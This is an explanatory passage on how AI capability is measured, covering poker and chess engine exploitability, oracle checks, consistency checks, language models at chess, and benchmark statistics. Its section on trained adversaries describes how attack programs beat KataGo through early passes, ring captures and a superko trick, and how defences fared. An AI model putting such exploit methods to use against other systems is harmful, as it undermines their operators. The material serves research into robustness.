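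Bowling and colleagues also used exact exploitability to check how informative earlier match results had been. The table gives losses in thousandths of a big blind per game for Cepheus and some of its predecessors.

| Program | Loss to its worst opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
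| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly won a match against professional poker players in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, but its worst-case loss was almost twice as large. Its designers had solved a simplified game in pieces, which allows a more detailed model of the game but gives no guarantee about the worst case. Professionals commonly aim to win about 50 thousandths of a big blind per game from a weaker player. An ideal opponent could have won nearly nine times that from Hyperborean 2009, even though its result against Cepheus made it look like an improvement on Polaris.

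Luck adds to the problem. After 100,000 ordinary games, the margin of error on a program's average result is still about 31 thousandths either way, more than any of the losses to Cepheus in the table. Bowling and colleagues had to play a million deals with each program, playing each deal twice with the positions swapped, to reduce the margin to about 3 thousandths.

The exact calculation puts an upper bound on Cepheus's losses because it covers every possible opponent. Nobody can do the same for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, so evaluators instead train an attacker against one particular program. The attacker's success gives only a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more. A failed attack may mean that the program is safe or that the attack was poor. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023)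 mentions one such attack by Timbers and colleagues on a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used a moderate amount.

### Mistakes against an oracle

Exploitability measures how much a program can lose but does not show which moves are wrong, as an oracle can. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, with endgame tablebases. Leela's neural network assigns a probability to each move and estimates the result of the game. The program can play the most probable move or use both outputs to guide a search.

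Haque and colleagues tested about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, leaving out those where every move leads to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The error rates for all the endings combined were as follows.

| | Network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Network early in its training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
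| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong version made 714 mistakes, about one in 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. Training and search each removed most of the mistakes.

Errors were more common in rarer kinds of position. In queen against rook endings, the player to move could win most positions and could only draw 3.4% of them. The strong network alone made errors in 2% of those draws, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. Network errors were also more common in positions at an uncommon distance from checkmate, perhaps because the network had seen fewer such positions in training.

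Search occasionally led to a worse move. In one position, the network's most probable move was a pawn move that wins, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. The search relied on the network's estimate of the position after the king move, which was too high. It needed about 2,700 simulations to choose the winning pawn move.

A program could have an error rate of zero by this measure and still fail to win from a winning position. It could keep the position winning on every move without ever getting closer to checkmate, and the game would end in a draw under the fifty-move rule. Haque and colleagues left this problem for later work.

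Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to Stockfish and to a 1% sample of some five-piece endings. Stockfish relies mainly on a fast alpha-beta search and uses a small neural network to evaluate positions. Without search, Stockfish made errors in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Stockfish made fewer errors in three-piece endings and in most of the five-piece endings, while Leela did better in most four-piece endings.

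Sadmine and colleagues then let both programs search 400 positions per move in four groups of positions where their results had differed most. The errors fell sharply and the gap narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead. This doesn't show that Leela plays endgames better in practice, because the researchers had set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, far below its full strength, and it normally examines millions of positions per second.

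Even so, the raw networks made some surprising errors. In winning positions with queen and rook against a lone pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came when the pawn was under attack, and a human player would rarely miss the chance to take it.

### Strong play and perfect play

Chess tablebases cover only the end of the game, but in smaller games an oracle can check every move from the start. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu did this with programs they had trained on Connect Four and Chomp using AlphaZero's method. They distinguish superhuman play from perfect play, which they define as making an optimal move in every legal position.

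In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. An exact solver classifies each position as won or lost for the player to move. From a won position, a perfect player always moves to a position that is lost for the opponent.

For each board, Kong and colleagues recorded 60 games of a program playing itself, and checked the moves with a solver. They also tested positions reached by random legal moves.

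| Game | Moves matching the oracle | Games without a mistake | Matches from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |

On square Chomp boards of 9×9 and 10×10, the sample games contained no errors. Square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side. Rectangular boards have no such simple strategy, and the program's play became unreliable when a single column was added.

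The Connect Four figure probably overstates how often the program gave up a win or a draw. The solver's scores favour faster wins, so a move that wins more slowly seems to count as an error. Haque and colleagues would have counted it as correct. Researchers who report an error rate therefore have to define an error, just as those who claim perfect play have to state how the game is scored.

Many of the mistakes had gone unnoticed because the player who made them still won. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent then made a mistake. A program that trains against itself learns from such games that a losing position is good.

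Kong and colleagues then added the oracle's best moves to the training. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the new program played all 60 games without a mistake but found the right move in only 29 of 35 random positions. The 60 games aren't a weak solution either, because they include only the replies the program made against itself. On the 9×10 board, only 34 of 60 games were perfect, but the moves in all 34 random positions were correct. In Connect Four, the extra training raised the match rate to 84.9% but still produced no perfect games.

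The study used small samples and three training runs per setting, and its programs were much weaker than the best Connect Four programs, which play perfectly. It shows that self-play can stop short of perfect play even in a small game, but it does not show how far leading chess or Go programs fall short.

### Trained adversaries in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. To look for weaknesses, Wang and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. They released the first results in 2022.

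An adversary learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that worked against KataGo in particular. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo was behind at that point under the computer rules in use. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then prevented such passes and trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

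Search in these experiments is measured in visits, each of which adds one evaluated position to the program's look-ahead. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays well above the best human level, yet the second adversary won 97.3% of games against it. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversaries are poor Go players. Amateurs beat them, the adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results. KataGo's rating came from games against opponents that didn't play this way, so it didn't reflect the weakness.

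People can use the method too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the ring attack against several other leading Go programs.

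KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The other was to replace the type of neural network that most Go programs use with a vision transformer, in case that type had caused the blind spot. The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program.

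| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
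| Nine rounds of training | ring, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row was new. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocked the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for every move the rule forbids.

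The attacker's 91% win rate gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the program averaged −0.82. With colours alternating, perfect play can't average below 0, and the worst possible average is −1. By this measure, the program was close to maximally exploitable at 512 visits, although it needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

The defences did make attacks harder. KataGo's added positions stopped the original adversary completely, and the victim trained over nine rounds lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already trained against. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the old network design cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both players misjudge.

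The attacks also have limits. Training the new adversary against the nine-round program took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program, but its win rate collapsed when the defender searched more. The gift attack also weakened with deeper search. Adversaries need many practice games against a copy of their victim, and the victim can't learn from its defeats in the meantime. The attacks show that each defended program had a weakness that an adversary could reach in play, but not how often ordinary opponents would run into it.

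### Consistency checks

Evaluators can sometimes prove that a program is wrong without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for groups of inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a program's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

Chess has several such relations. Swapping the colours and reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Rotating the board doesn't change it either, if there are no pawns and castling isn't possible. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after that move. It should also stay the same, apart from small changes in uncertainty, when the program plays the move it considers best.

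Fluri and colleagues ran these checks on Leela with a search of 400 positions. Leela's evaluations go from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should agree differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
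| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Small differences in evaluation don't matter much, since an evaluation of 0.3 reflects uncertainty about a game that is a win, draw or loss under perfect play. Large ones can lose games. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed a checkmating attack.

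Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and alters the most promising positions. It found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. The failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to what a determined opponent could find.

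The method also works in areas such as forecasting, where no oracle can exist yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, for the probabilities of future events. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Instructing the model to consider both versions of the question reduced this to 2.9%. But improving a model on one check doesn't necessarily make it more consistent in general. With the same instruction, large differences between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3% of cases.

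Consistency checks can show that a program makes mistakes, but passing them all doesn't show that it plays well. A chess program that rated every position as exactly equal would be useless, yet it would satisfy all four relations in the table.

### General-purpose models at the board

Stockfish and KataGo were built for one game each. General-purpose language models can play many games from a written description, though for a long time they played badly. In 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where these models play each other. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, Chess.com's report on the launch, includes an announcement that the models were playing games "not very well". OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, according to Chessdom.

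*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and the results for models available in February 2026. In chess, a model receives the position and the list of earlier moves as text and must reply with a move. It gets no list of legal moves and can't use tools. If it proposes an illegal move, it gets three more attempts, and it loses the game if those are all illegal too. Each pair of models plays 40 games, half with each colour.

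The ratings set the lowest model at 0. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 1297, o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. At these ratings, Gemini 3 Pro would be expected to score about 99.8% against Claude Opus 4.5 but only 54% against Gemini 3 Flash, and 40 games are too few to distinguish a 54% score from an even one. Because the zero is arbitrary, a Game Arena rating of 1325 can't be compared with a human player's 1325.

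A better comparison requires opponents whose strength is already known. The website chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* uses conventional chess programs as reference points to estimate ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess. The highest-rated language model is a version of Gemini 4 released in November 2026, at about 2240. That estimate is based on 13 games and has a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449. It corresponds to roughly 2130 on the international chess federation's scale, the level of a strong club player. Chessdom reports that Stockfish has passed 3700. That rating comes from a different pool of opponents, but the gap is too large for this to explain.

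Unlike engine ratings, these ratings also depend on how well a model recognizes legal moves. Conventional chess programs generate only legal moves, while a language model has to work out from the text which moves are legal. The Gemini 4 version gets this right 99.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, about 8% of 40-move games would include at least one illegal attempt. chessbenchllm allows one retry per move and Game Arena allows three, so a model that often attempts illegal moves could be rated differently under the two sets of rules. The ban on tools matters even more. A model that could run Stockfish would play at Stockfish's level, but its rating would describe the combined system.

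Game Arena has since added other games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents poker as a test of decisions under uncertainty and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, as a test of persuasion and of detecting deception. The poker game has two players and no fixed bet sizes. Each pair of models plays 20,000 hands, and they play every set of deals twice with the cards swapped to reduce the effect of luck.

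The poker ranking depends on winnings against the other models, but as with Cepheus's predecessors, such winnings can be a poor guide to worst-case performance. Calculating a language model's exploitability would require knowing its probability of choosing each action in every situation. In Game Arena, those probabilities can also change from hand to hand, because the model sees up to 99 earlier hands and is supposed to adapt to its opponent.

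Plomecka and colleagues describe a version of Game Arena with ten games, including checkers and Connect Four, for which an exact standard already exists. The leaderboard ranks models by their results against each other, so a model could come first in Connect Four while regularly throwing away won positions, as long as its opponents did so more often. A solver could find each of those mistakes.

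## What does a benchmark score show about tasks that were not tested?

A benchmark score is a model's average on a sample of tasks. To use it to predict performance on other tasks, an evaluator has to estimate how much the average depends on which tasks were sampled. The evaluator also has to assume that the new tasks resemble the tested ones, which is much harder to check.

### From a domain to a score

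The makers of a benchmark first choose a domain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as a worked example. GSM8K's domain is mathematical reasoning, in the form of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren.

The makers then write or collect items. Annotators wrote the GSM8K problems from scratch. For GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, experts also tried each other's questions to confirm that, for example, physicists found the chemistry questions hard. *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, credits this effort for the two years models took to master GPQA.

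Next, an evaluator runs the model on every item with the same instructions, tools and limits on computation, and grades the answers. A GSM8K answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. Programming benchmarks usually run the model's code against a set of tests, and another language model often grades answers to open-ended questions. The score is the average of the grades.

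Benchmarks can grade correct solutions as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of them, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. In one case, the task description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also checked fixes for two other bugs. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

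### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen collection of possible items. Let μ be the model's success rate on that whole collection. The score s on a single item is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. Since s² = s, its variance is

Var(s) = E[s²] − (E[s])² = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

The sum of n independent scores has n times this variance. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves μ(1 − μ)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

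SE = √(μ(1 − μ)/n).

The evaluator doesn't know μ and uses the observed score instead. If a model gets 320 of 400 items right, its score is 80% and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 76% to 84%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

Running the same items again helps less, because it removes only the randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, so two-thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the answers and one-third from the choice of items. Even endless repetition would leave the standard error at 58% of its original size.

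Small gaps between models' scores on a small benchmark are weak evidence that one model is better. Comparing two models question by question improves precision, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Even with this method, Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, an evaluator needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, re-examines a public comparison of several models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

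### A perfect score

If a model gets every item right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real benchmark with 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large samples.) In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends other intervals that remain accurate for small samples.

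For a perfect score, the bound is easy to derive. Suppose the model fails each item independently with probability f. It then completes n items without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 400 items, f is 0.75%. A model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. At a failure rate of 0.75%, a model that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail on 75 of them.

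The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n is reasonably large.

| Independent items without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from three million items to about 4.7 million. The items also have to be new. Running the same 400 items 7,500 times produces three million trials, but they give a precise failure rate only for those 400 items.

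*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an invented law firm that will accept defects in at most 3% of the memos that an AI system drafts and a lawyer reviews. If 2 out of 200 memos are defective, the observed rate is only 1%, but the upper confidence bound is 3.11%, so the firm can't yet conclude that the system meets its standard.

### Related items

These calculations treat items as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so a second question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a different passage.

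Miller corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of different items i and j in the same group:

SE²(grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score. If the items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For an Anthropic model on DROP, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions were thus about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10.

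The correction doesn't help with a perfect score, because every item's score then equals the average and the extra terms are all zero. Suppose the 400 items without a failure form 40 groups of ten, and the items in each group always succeed or fail together. The evaluator then has only 40 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2% instead of 0.75%.

Using the same grader for every item also links the items' scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The reliability of these benchmarks, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, approaches a ceiling as items are added. With a single judge, the ceiling is 0.60 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 0.79 on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark. With 30 items, a reliability of 0.8 requires 25 judges on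 MT-Bench and two on Arena-Hard.

### New tasks from the same source

Even a correct confidence interval applies only to items from the same distribution as the test, meaning items chosen and weighted by the same rule. The American mathematics competition AIME forbids calculators, so its problem writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on such problems wouldn't predict how a model performs with larger numbers. Adding a million more AIME-style problems would make the standard error tiny, but the score still wouldn't predict this.

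Few benchmarks draw their items at random from a defined set of tasks. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. For most of the others, it is unclear what larger set of tasks the standard error applies to.

### Leaked items

A model may have seen the test items during training. If it can solve 70% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. The standard error does not show this inflation, because it measures only the variation between items.

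SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from open-source projects, which many AI developers use for training. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce original human-written fixes. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected meaningful progress in software development. The 80.9% could be too high or too low, because training on the benchmark's problems raises scores while flawed tests lower them.

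One remedy is to keep test items private. Epoch AI publishes detailed records of many of its test runs but blocks automated visitors so that the items don't end up in training data. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, it shows the models' work on only ten public questions. But outsiders can't check private items for grading errors like those in SWE-bench Verified.

Another remedy is to use new items. When researchers wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that the original problems had leaked. A single new set will leak too, so some researchers want a continuous supply. In Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?*, Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen proposes "infinity benchmarks", which draw on a growing pool of old and new test data. But the pool's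 difficulty can change over time, so evaluators would have to re-test older models before comparing scores.

### Narrow item formats

The format of a question can raise or lower a score. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions on a test without seeing any options. If the test gives four options per question and the model guesses the rest at random, it will score about 70%. A strict output format lowers the score if the model solves a problem but formats its answer incorrectly.

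In the review by Bean and colleagues, 18.5% of the benchmarks used only multiple-choice questions, and 21.1% required structured answers in formats such as JSON, a strict notation for data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures don't measure how much narrow formats distort scores. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skill separately and letting models retry after a formatting error.

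*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) looks for items that fit poorly with the rest of a test, for example because a quirk of format or an accidental cue affects the answer. This can expose an odd item among good ones, but is less likely to help if every item has the same quirk, since the items will then fit together well.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes classic benchmarks as sets of short, text-only questions that are easy to grade and easier for human experts than for models. It suggests relaxing one of these features at a time, for example by adding images or setting longer tasks. The resulting benchmarks take more time and money to make.

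### Changed prompts and tools

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether irrelevant text affects a model's answers. They gave eight models up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times with the question alone and 20 times with the question placed after about 21,000 characters of made-up words. They used ten different passages of made-up words.

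If Δ_i is the change in the success rate on question i, the change in the benchmark score is the average of Δ_i. Instability is the average of |Δ_i|, the size of each change regardless of direction. If a benchmark has two questions, and one goes from 80% to 60% while the other goes from 60% to 80%, the score stays the same but instability is 20 points.

Reynolds calculated that, across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change was 0.7 points in the average score and nearly 7 points in the success rate on individual questions. Part of the change on individual questions is noise, because success rates over 20 runs vary by chance. Zhang and colleagues' correction for this reduces the median to about 4 points. The 32 results also aren't independent, because they involve the same questions and several related models.

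The table gives four of the results, in percentage points. The last two columns include the correction for noise.

| Model and benchmark | Score without added text | Change in score | Average movement per question | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
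| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. GPT-5.4's overall score fell by only 2.1 points, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 26 points. The effect also appeared when real web pages or earlier, unrelated questions replaced the made-up words.

An AI system's answers to the same question can vary a great deal even under fixed conditions. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a version of GPT-5.1 with access to tools answered 200 questions about scientific simulations four times each. It got 42 right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right on some attempts and wrong on others.

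Knowing in advance which items are unstable would be useful. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the changes in different models, so a question that became harder for one model was hardly more likely to become harder for another. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) reports more agreement on a benchmark of questions about documents. Across pairs of ten leading model configurations, it found 84 cases in which an item was among the least stable for both, compared with 9.4 expected by chance. Among items of similar difficulty, the overlap was still 5.6 times the chance level.

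The two studies used different benchmarks and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. Models may be unstable on some of the same items but not change in the same direction. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a model's uncertainty about a question was modestly related to the size of the change but not to its direction.

One remedy is to test several phrasings of each question, as Jo and Wilson recommend in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, first posted in 2025. They describe writing an item as drawing a question and a way to phrase it. Most benchmarks have many questions but only one phrasing of each, often from the same few writers. Jo and Wilson would treat the phrasings of a question as a group of related items, so ten phrasings of each of 40 questions don't count as 400 independent items. The phrasings also can't fully represent what users will write, because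 nobody knows the distribution of users' prompts.

Changes in tools cause a similar problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores collected from outside sources generally involve different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. A difference between two such scores may come from the scaffolds. Some evaluators might allow a calculator on GSM8K and others might not, so Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 and having the grader calculate the result.

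### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its instructions, giving it tools or allowing it more computation. Zhang and colleagues varied the computation by running GPT-5.5 on the same MMLU-Pro questions with different amounts of reasoning, the text that a model generates before it answers.

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
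|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Low | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Medium | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| High | 89.5% | 90.1% |

Testing GPT-5.5 only without reasoning would have underestimated its performance by about ten points. A score from weak elicitation is therefore a lower bound on how well the model can do on the same items under better conditions. Even 90.1% may be a lower bound, since nobody has tried every prompt and tool. These lower bounds hold if leaks and lucky guesses haven't inflated the scores, and they are still subject to standard error.

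Better elicitation can also find successes that are too rare to be useful. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers the models were unlikely to produce. The models could do the tasks, but a user who asked once would usually have got a worse answer. Likewise, the 80.2% is the relevant score for someone who plans to run GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

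Evaluators can try several settings and report the score for each. But if they use the test items to choose the best of many settings, some of the improvement will be luck. In Reynolds's example, the law firm avoids this by developing its instructions on older files and testing the finished system on later files it has set aside.

### Construct validity

A benchmark can have a small standard error, private items and careful elicitation and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. GSM8K's makers attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A model that fails an item may have misread the problem or reasoned badly, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

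To find out how benchmark makers deal with this, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

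| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability to be measured | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues found a weakness in nearly every paper. Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, often because the benchmark concerned something like "harmlessness" that researchers understand in different ways. Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) targeted an ability made up of several others, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring those components separately.

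Many of the expert judgments were difficult. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It measures how well researchers justified their benchmarks, and a poorly justified benchmark may still predict performance well. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but see less support for treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

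### Theories of capability

Jo and Wilson argue that a score supports a claim about capability only under a stated theory of what capability is and how it produces answers. Reporting an average already implies such a theory, in which every item is equally informative and errors are random. The same answers can support different conclusions under other theories.

Suppose a test has 20 addition problems and 20 problems that require both addition and subtraction, such as 3 + 4 − 1. A model solves all of the first group and none of the second, for a score of 50%. If capability is average performance, the best forecast for another test is 50%. If capability is a set of skills, the model has learned addition but not subtraction, so the forecast is close to 100% for an addition test and close to 0% for a subtraction test. Both theories predict 50% on a new test with the same mixture of problems,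 but their forecasts differ for almost any other test.

Jo and Wilson compared four theories using seven open models and eight tasks. The models' rankings were mostly similar across the theories, but some conclusions changed. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on the task with easier questions under a theory that accounts for question difficulty. Estimates of social reasoning were much higher under a theory that allowed for gaps in general knowledge, since those gaps could explain some of the failures. The researchers decided which skills each task required, so a mistake there would affect the estimates.

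They recommend that evaluators publish an "evaluation card" stating what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve and which conditions varied. Where possible, evaluators should also check whether their conclusions hold under another theory.

One objection is that developers mainly need a quick and simple way to compare versions of a model. Jo and Wilson accept this use but note that people often repeat the scores later as evidence of general progress. Another objection is that benchmarks should predict results in practice, whether or not their scores can be interpreted as measures of ability. Jo and Wilson reply that prediction and interpretation complement each other.

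For a single, well-defined use, an evaluator can often avoid the question by testing the system on a sample of the actual work. In the example, Reynolds's law firm tests its system on 200 past requests of each type it wants to handle. The firm can then estimate the defect rate on future requests of the same type without a theory of legal reasoning, provided that the system, the review procedure and the mix of requests stay the same. The system meets the firm's standard for questions about termination clauses, with one defective memo in 200, but fails for questions about how much notice an employee should receive, with 18. A combined score for employment law would have hidden this difference.

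## How is depth measured when there is no perfect player to compare with?

There is no perfect programmer or research mathematician to compare an AI system with, so evaluators measure depth in these fields with substitutes. They use hard exam questions, unsolved problems and long tasks mainly to measure the capability ceiling, the hardest work a system can do. They repeat easy tasks to measure the reliability floor. Experts also grade a system's work to compare it with that of particular people.

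### Hard questions with known answers

Tier 4 is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

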